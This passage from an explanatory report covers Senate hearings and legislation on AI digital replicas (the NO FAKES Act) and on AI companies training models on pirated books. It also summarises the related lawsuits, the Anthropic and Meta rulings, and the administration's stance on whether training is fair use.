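Another question was who would control the right. A young singer might sign it over to a record company in a first contract and then have no say over what the company's replica sang. According to Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Senate Holds Hearing on Ways to Improve Draft Digital Replica Bill*, opinion at the hearing was moving toward limits on transfers and licenses, though people disagreed about where the limits should be. The article describes this shift as important because broad licensing works against the bill's stated purpose of protecting individuals.

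The sponsors responded mainly by rewriting the bill. The current text requires notice or knowledge before anyone is liable and limits the length of licenses. The 2026 version added the counter-notice and an exemption for libraries, archives and research institutions, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*. It also made technical changes for streaming services. The sponsors still kept a single property right to cover very different harms, from a fake duet to fake pornography.

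### The privacy panel's hearing on deepfakes

Two weeks before the IP panel's hearing, the privacy panel held one on election deepfakes, which is recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2025). After Blackburn became its chair, the privacy panel turned to the NO FAKES Act.

That hearing took place on May 21, 2025, two days after President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Klobuchar and Cruz wrote the law, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent. Platforms have to remove such images within 48 hours of a complaint. Klobuchar told the panel that she had raised the bill with the president and the First Lady at the inaugural lunch, and that the First Lady went on to support it.

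The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2025), lists five witnesses:

- Martina McBride, a country singer;
- Mitch Glazier, head of the Recording Industry Association of America;
- Christen Price, a lawyer at the National Center on Sexual Exploitation;
- Justin Brookman, director of technology policy at Consumer Reports;
- Suzana Carlos, head of music policy at YouTube.

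Price gave most of the evidence on sexual imagery. She cited a 2023 report that deepfake pornography had grown by 464 percent in a year, and said that 98 percent of all deepfake videos were pornographic and 99 percent of their targets were women. These percentages describe videos, so they leave out voice clones used in phone scams. Price also described how a boy had turned a high school student's Instagram photo into a deepfake and passed it around on Snapchat. The student had never met him, and two years later she still hadn't managed to get all the images removed. Blackburn added that reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children involving generative AI had risen by 1,325 percent between 2023 and 2024.

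On fraud, Brookman described a Consumer Reports test of six voice-cloning tools easily found online. Four had no reasonable technical check that the person being cloned had agreed, and customers only had to tick a box saying so. McBride knew of a fan who had sold a house and sent the money to someone posing as her, though she didn't say whether the impostor had used AI. Klobuchar mentioned a staff member's family who got a call impersonating their son, a Marine. They realized it wasn't him because he couldn't phone from where he was deployed.

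The NO FAKES Act addresses the first kind of harm much better than the second. Price explained that the TAKE IT DOWN Act relies on prosecutors and regulators, whereas the NO FAKES Act would let victims sue for themselves. But the makers of the cloning tools in Brookman's test would probably not be liable under the current text if the tools can copy anyone's voice and aren't marketed for copying particular people without permission. Brookman mostly proposed other measures, such as more staff for the Federal Trade Commission and stricter duties for companies whose tools are likely to cause harm.

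Carlos gave the sponsors the public support of a large platform, which they had lacked in 2024. YouTube already accepted removal requests from people whose voice or likeness someone had copied, so the bill's system was familiar, and Google wanted one national framework. When Blackburn asked how long a removal took, Carlos didn't know. Removal time matters because the NO FAKES Act has no fixed deadline like the 48 hours in the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Coons raised the concern that platforms would remove too much, and Carlos replied that the exceptions for parody, satire and news had made YouTube comfortable with the bill.

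No witness argued against the bill, though Ramsey had partly done so a year earlier. The hostile questions came from Hawley, who supported stronger rights but distrusted YouTube. He cited a *Forbes* report that the company had promoted more than 100 videos showcasing AI deepfake pornography, some with instructions for making it. He then asked whether YouTube gave artists' uploads to Google to train AI models. Carlos said it shared data "in accordance with our agreements," which Hawley took to mean that artists had consented simply by accepting the terms of service.

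The IP panel had treated replicas mainly as a problem of designing a new right, and half of its witnesses came from businesses that would license replicas, make films with them or distribute them. Blackburn's panel focused more on victims, including teenagers and people who had lost their savings. Its hearing helped the sponsors present the bill as protection for everyone, but the bill kept the IP panel's legal approach of property rights, licenses and notices to platforms.

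The bill's two lead sponsors had roles on both panels. Blackburn chaired the privacy panel and sat on the IP panel. Coons had chaired the IP panel's hearing and was on the privacy panel in 2025. Tillis wasn't a member of the privacy panel but attended Blackburn's hearing, so all four of the bill's original sponsors were there.

### The committee vote and the Senate floor

By May 2026 the bill had 16 sponsors, 11 of them on the 22-member Judiciary Committee. The committee approved it on June 18 by a unanimous voice vote, according to an alert by Donaldson (2026) for the law firm Holland & Knight. The approved version replaced the whole text, though most of the bill stayed the same.

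One change protects people who create a replica by accident. If a generated face accidentally resembles a real person, that person can't win damages unless they have public recognition and their likeness has commercial value. Coons had promised protection "no matter if you're Taylor Swift or an 8th grader in Wilmington," according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, from the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn. Under this change, Swift would have a stronger claim than the 8th grader over an accidental resemblance. Another change exempts characters that players generate or customize in video games from the rules on user uploads.

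Some senators had reservations about the bill despite the unanimous vote, which was taken by voice and didn't record how each senator voted. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* reports that three Republicans, Cruz, Mike Lee of Utah and Eric Schmitt of Missouri, raised First Amendment concerns at the markup, while Padilla brought up the duties the bill places on platforms. The American Civil Liberties Union and NetChoice, a technology trade group, opposed the bill, according to Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*. NetChoice argued that it gives platforms a "dangerous financial incentive" to remove lawful material.

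The bill's text gives critics some support. A platform that wrongly leaves a replica up may owe $25,000 or more, but it faces no penalty under the bill for wrongly taking down a parody after a complaint. The bill limits a platform's liability to actual damages if it reasonably believed the material wasn't a digital replica, but not if it recognized a replica and reasonably but mistakenly thought it was parody. Extending the limit to such mistakes would answer part of the critics' objection without changing the right the bill creates.

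Grassley reported the bill to the full Senate on June 24. On September 30 Blackburn asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which requires no recorded vote but allows any one senator to block a bill. Cruz alone blocked it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). He had co-written the TAKE IT DOWN Act and had let the NO FAKES Act out of committee three months earlier. The White House's AI framework also supported protection for likenesses, but he still objected.

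As of early December 2026 the bill had not become law, and it will expire when the Congress ends in January unless both houses pass it before then. The House version, from María Elvira Salazar, a Florida Republican, and Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat, would expire too. Any new Senate version will need other Republicans to lead it, because Blackburn and Tillis are leaving. Katie Britt of Alabama, who sits on the Judiciary Committee and cosponsored the 2026 bill, is one possibility.

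## The crime subcommittee's 2025 hearing on pirated books, and the bills on AI training

On July 16, 2025, eight weeks after Blackburn's deepfakes hearing, Hawley held a crime subcommittee hearing on AI training titled "Too Big to Prosecute?" He opened it by saying that it concerned "the largest intellectual property theft in American history." Earlier hearings had dealt mostly with permission and payment, but Hawley asked how the companies had obtained the books and whether anyone had committed a crime in doing so.

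### How copyright came before a crime panel

Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and others were accused of taking books from shadow libraries, websites that distribute pirated books and articles, often by torrenting. A torrent user's computer downloads pieces of a file from many other users and normally uploads the pieces it already has at the same time. A company that torrents a pirated novel may therefore be distributing copies as well as making one, and copyright law gives the author control over both.

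Hawley said the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security regularly prosecuted individuals for the same behavior, while the technology companies were "getting off scot-free." This comparison made the hearing about law enforcement, which the crime subcommittee oversees.

The transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Too Big to Prosecute?* (2026) lists only three senators as present: Hawley, Durbin and Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat. Welch, a member of the IP panel, came as a visitor, as the committee's rules allow, so only two of the crime panel's 11 members attended. Hawley had moved the hearing because of business on the Senate floor, which may explain some of the absences. Klobuchar and Coons submitted documents for the record.

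Four of the five witnesses thought the companies had done wrong, and no AI company testified. That September, Hawley held a hearing on chatbots in the same subcommittee, where parents described how their children had come to harm after talking to chatbots. The two hearings involved the same companies but otherwise had little in common. Hawley also raised copyright at the committee's 2026 hearing on Chinese theft of intellectual property.

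### The evidence against Meta

Maxwell Pritt, a lawyer representing authors in a lawsuit against Meta, gave most of the factual evidence. He said Meta had pirated well over 200 terabytes of books and articles and had sent more than 40 terabytes to other users. These were one side's allegations in a case still before a judge, though Pritt based them on documents Meta had handed over. Hawley sometimes went further than Pritt, speaking of "billions of works" where Pritt had said many millions.

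According to Pritt, Meta had assigned two employees to look into licensing part-time. The company considered spending tens of millions of dollars, possibly hundreds of millions, before deciding that licensing would take too long. Pritt first said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had approved the use of pirated books, but later said only that employees had "escalated" the decision to Zuckerberg.

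Hawley displayed internal messages on posters. One Meta engineer wrote that using pirated material "should be beyond our ethical threshold." Another wrote that torrenting from a company laptop "doesn't feel right." A third explained that Meta was avoiding its own servers because of the "risk of tracing back the seeder," the computer uploading the files. Pritt said Meta had used rented Amazon servers instead. Hawley took an engineer's remark about "not letting the bad guys win" to refer to China, but Pritt said it probably referred to OpenAI and other competitors.

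David Baldacci, a thriller writer with 60 novels, said his son had asked ChatGPT for a plot in the style of a Baldacci novel. Within seconds it produced three pages with plot lines, twists and character names from Baldacci's books. He said it felt as if someone had "backed up a truck to my imagination." He had also learned through a class action that at least 44 of his novels had gone into training data. Baldacci said he already licensed his work to foreign publishers and film companies and would consider an offer from an AI company.

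Michael Smith of Carnegie Mellon University had studied digital piracy for 25 years. In 2020 he and colleagues reviewed more than 40 peer-reviewed papers for the Patent and Trademark Office and concluded that piracy reduces creators' income and weakens the incentive to invest in new work, and that enforcement can reverse both effects. Smith expected AI training on pirated books to do the same harm. But the older research mostly concerned people who downloaded a song or film instead of paying for it, and people don't download Meta's model to read a novel. Smith also said that an author negotiating with a company that can take the book anyway does so "with a gun held to your head," an argument that doesn't depend on whether AI training replaces sales as downloading did.

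Durbin said he once owned a restaurant with live music and got a call from a man who had counted the songs the band played. The restaurant then started paying monthly fees to ASCAP and BMI, which license music for many songwriters at once. Durbin told the story as a joke at his own expense, but no one came closer to describing how a company might pay thousands of authors without negotiating with each of them.

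### Whether it was a crime

Bhamati Viswanathan, a law professor at New England Law School, told Hawley that copyright infringement is criminal when it is willful and done for commercial advantage or gain. Viswanathan thought Meta's conduct met both conditions.

Section 506 of the Copyright Act supports this description but is broader, because a conviction doesn't require commercial gain. A person can also be guilty of willfully copying or distributing works worth more than $1,000 at retail within 180 days, and a separate provision covers leaks of unreleased works. Under the section, proof of copying isn't enough by itself to establish willfulness.

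Meta clearly wanted a commercial product, so the argument was about whether it had infringed willfully. Viswanathan said it was enough that Meta knew its conduct was wrong, even if no one there could name the statute. Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, said the government would have to show that Meta knew this particular copying was illegal. Most federal courts have taken something close to Lee's view. The engineers' worried messages help a prosecutor under either test, but they don't establish what the people who made the decision believed, particularly if the company's lawyers had told them the copying was fair use.

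Lee pointed out that Vince Chhabria, the judge in the authors' case against Meta, had seen both the messages and the lawyers' advice. Chhabria had declined to apply the crime-fraud exception, which removes confidentiality from legal advice that a client used to further a crime or fraud. His decision is useful evidence for Meta, but it concerned confidential documents and didn't clear the company of a crime. When Durbin asked Pritt how the torrenting affected criminal willfulness, Pritt left the question to the professors and said only that the piracy was knowing and intentional by civil standards.

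A criminal case also needs an underlying infringement. If the copying was fair use, there is nothing to prosecute, however guilty the engineers felt.

### Lee's case for waiting

Lee was the only witness to defend the companies' legal position. He argued that training has a highly transformative purpose, because a model learns statistical relationships among words and can then translate, do research or write new text. He said university researchers had discovered that larger and more varied training collections improve models, well before large companies began using them.

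Lee didn't claim that all training is fair use. He said a model that routinely reproduced the books it was trained on might fail the fair use test, and an author who could prove market harm from the copying of protected expression would probably win. If ChatGPT could so easily reproduce Baldacci's novels, he said, the authors should put that in their complaints. He argued that Congress should wait for the courts because the cases were difficult and the United States was competing with China. In a written statement, Lee (2025) counted 44 pending copyright suits against AI companies.

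Durbin objected that this left Baldacci to prove a loss after a company had taken his work. Lee replied that the company has the initial burden of showing fair use, and authors must then answer its evidence. Hawley challenged Lee's appeal to the national interest, asking whether he meant that American corporations would benefit while American citizens lost their rights. Hawley's questioning was effective, but it did not answer Lee's practical point. A statute written in July 2025 would have come just as judges were starting to disagree about the questions it had to address.

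### The Anthropic and Meta rulings

Lee relied on two rulings that federal judges in Northern California had issued within days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup held that training a language model on the plaintiffs' books was fair use. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Chhabria also ruled for Meta, but on much narrower grounds.

Chhabria thought AI companies would usually need to pay for training data, because models could flood the market with competing books and so discourage people from writing. The 13 authors suing Meta lost because they had produced no evidence of such harm, as PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) notes. Contreras (2026), a law professor's summary of the cases, attributes the loss to "poor lawyering." Alsup and Lee both rejected the flooding theory, and Lee regarded Chhabria's remarks on it as dicta, comments that weren't needed to decide the case.

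The judges also disagreed about pirated copies, the subject of Hawley's hearing. Anthropic had downloaded more than 7 million pirated books and kept them as a permanent general library, including some it never used for training. Alsup treated that library as a use separate from training and held that it wasn't fair. Chhabria considered Meta's downloading together with its purpose, training a model, and found both fair. He left open whether Meta had broken the law by uploading books to others.

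Lee and Pritt gave conflicting accounts of this at the hearing. Lee's was more accurate about the downloads. Pritt was right that no court had approved the uploads, and Lee agreed that those "may well be infringement and not fair use." Lee also described Alsup's view of pirated books as dicta, but Contreras lists it as a holding, and it left Anthropic facing a trial.

The disagreement affects how much of the conduct a prosecutor could charge. Alsup's approach treats building a pirated library as infringement before any training begins, while under Chhabria's, a company that downloads books only for training may not have infringed unless it also shares them.

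### What the courts have done since

Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion instead of going to trial. The agreement covers roughly half a million books at about $3,000 each. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) dates its approval to July 2026. Civil damages for willful infringement can reach $150,000 per work, so a trial could have been far more expensive. Because of the settlement, no appeals court will review Alsup's ruling in that case.

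The litigation against Meta continues. In June 2026 the 13 authors asked Chhabria to let them appeal his fair use ruling, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*, but Contreras recorded no such appeal at the end of July. The remaining dispute is over uploading. Van der Sar, in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*, writes that Meta now defends it as "part-and-parcel" of a fair use, on the grounds that torrenting was the most practical way to get the files and sharing is built into it. Other publishers suing Meta reply that the company could have changed the upload setting. On September 11, 2026, a magistrate judge ordered Meta to hand over the command histories of the servers it had used, which may show which side is right.

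The first trial over Meta's alleged piracy, in a suit brought by the publisher Entrepreneur Media, should start on May 3, 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026). It is a civil case, as was Anthropic's. The Copyright Act allows five years to bring a criminal charge, so the deadline for the torrenting that Pritt dated to 2024 would fall in 2029.

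The first appeals court decision to consider AI training came on September 29, 2026, when the Third Circuit upheld a ruling against Ross Intelligence. The start-up had built a legal search tool using material derived from headnotes in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Headnotes are short summaries of points of law in a judge's opinion. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the judges for treating them as copyrightable. The decision helps copyright owners, but Ross was building a direct competitor to the product it had copied from, and its tool didn't generate new text. The court called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case," according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*.

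The next major ruling on language models will probably come from Sidney Stein, the New York judge handling the combined cases of the *New York Times*, the Authors Guild and others against OpenAI and Microsoft. Both sides asked Stein in September 2026 to decide fair use without a trial. On November 6 he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). In one of them, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that knowingly using pirated sources should weigh heavily against fair use. Matthew Sag, who testified to the IP panel in 2023, takes a view closer to Chhabria's. In the *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), he treats the source of the copies as part of market harm, not as a separate use.

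Lee had asked Congress to let the courts work. His website's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) lists 138 suits as of August 29, 2026, more than three times the number he gave the panel.

### The bills on AI training

Hawley ended the hearing by saying that if Meta's conduct was legal, Congress should change the law. Five days later, on July 21, he and Blumenthal introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act. Welch's TRAIN Act, which Welch had promoted at the hearing, followed later that month. Blackburn had a part in three of the four main Senate proposals:

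| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act | Hawley, Blumenthal | Let people sue over the use of their copyrighted work or personal data without consent | Judiciary |
| TRAIN Act | Welch, Blackburn, Schiff, Hawley | Let copyright owners demand a developer's training records | Judiciary |
| COPIED Act | Maria Cantwell, Blackburn, Martin Heinrich | Restrict training on works that carry data about their origin | Commerce |
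| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Blackburn | Declare that unauthorized training on copyrighted works is not fair use | None (discussion draft) |

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill goes furthest of the three that senators have introduced. It would require companies to get a person's express consent before using their data, including personal information and copyrighted work, registered or not. Someone whose data a company used without consent could recover their actual losses, three times the company's profits from the use, or $1,000, whichever was greatest, and could also seek punitive damages. Because the bill would create a legal claim separate from copyright infringement, a company that won on fair use might still lose under it. The bill would cover both a novelist like Baldacci and someone who had only posted family photographs, as Hawley had wanted since the journalism hearing. The drawback is that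 a developer could hardly get consent from everyone whose words appear on the public web.

The TRAIN Act would let a copyright owner who believed in good faith that a developer had trained on their work get a subpoena from a court clerk, without first filing a lawsuit, for records identifying the works used. If the developer refused, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless it could show otherwise. Welch described the problem to the crime panel as "how do you know they used it?" Baldacci had found out through a class action, which an unknown writer can't easily start. The bill would help such a writer find out, but it doesn't change fair use, so the writer would still need to win that argument to get paid.

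Under the COPIED Act, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would help develop standards for provenance data, which records where content came from. Companies could not remove this data or train on work that carried it without the owner's consent. The bill would do little to protect books already in shadow libraries, because those copies carry no such data. It went to the Commerce Committee, where Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, was the senior minority member, so none of the three Judiciary subcommittees had jurisdiction over it.

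Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, published as a discussion draft in March 2026, would set the rule on fair use that Condé Nast's Roger Lynch had asked the privacy subcommittee for two years earlier. The rule is part of a long package that also covers children's online safety and digital replicas. The draft had no bill number, so the Senate could not refer it to a committee.

Kim (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from September 2026*, describes "significant movements" on copyright legislation in Congress just before the midterm recess. The three introduced bills, like the NO FAKES Act, will expire in January 2027 unless both houses pass them first.

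### The administration's position

The Trump administration disagrees with Hawley and Blackburn about training. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 states that training on copyrighted material "does not violate copyright laws." It suggests that Congress consider ways for copyright owners to license their work collectively, but advises against legislating on when a license is required. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill and Blackburn's draft would both legislate on that question. The TRAIN Act conflicts less with the framework, because a duty to disclose training data doesn't decide whether anyone must pay.

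On September 1, 2026, the Justice Department made much the same argument to Judge Stein in a brief supporting OpenAI. The brief appears to be the government's first intervention in the AI training cases, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026). Stein doesn't have to follow it. In the brief, reproduced in The Intercept's *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026), the department argues that training is "extraordinarily transformative" and that license fees would favor the largest technology companies, which might be the only ones able to afford them. Citing an article by Lee, it calls Chhabria's reasoning about market harm "deeply flawed," and it says the Copyright Office's similar view deserves no deference.

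The department compares a model to Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. It says that by Chhabria's logic, Didion would have owed Hemingway money for everything she later published. But Chhabria was worried about scale, and Didion could not have flooded the market for novels on her own.

The department says its brief addresses only training, which it separates from acquiring the works and producing output. The brief therefore leaves open Hawley's question of whether downloading books from a shadow library is legal. But the same department would have to bring any criminal case, and it has now told a federal court that restricting AI training would threaten national security.

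The filing surprised key government agencies, according to Fischer and Flynn (2026) in *Scoop*. Fischer (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Democratic lawmakers asked in November whether outside companies had influenced the department's position.
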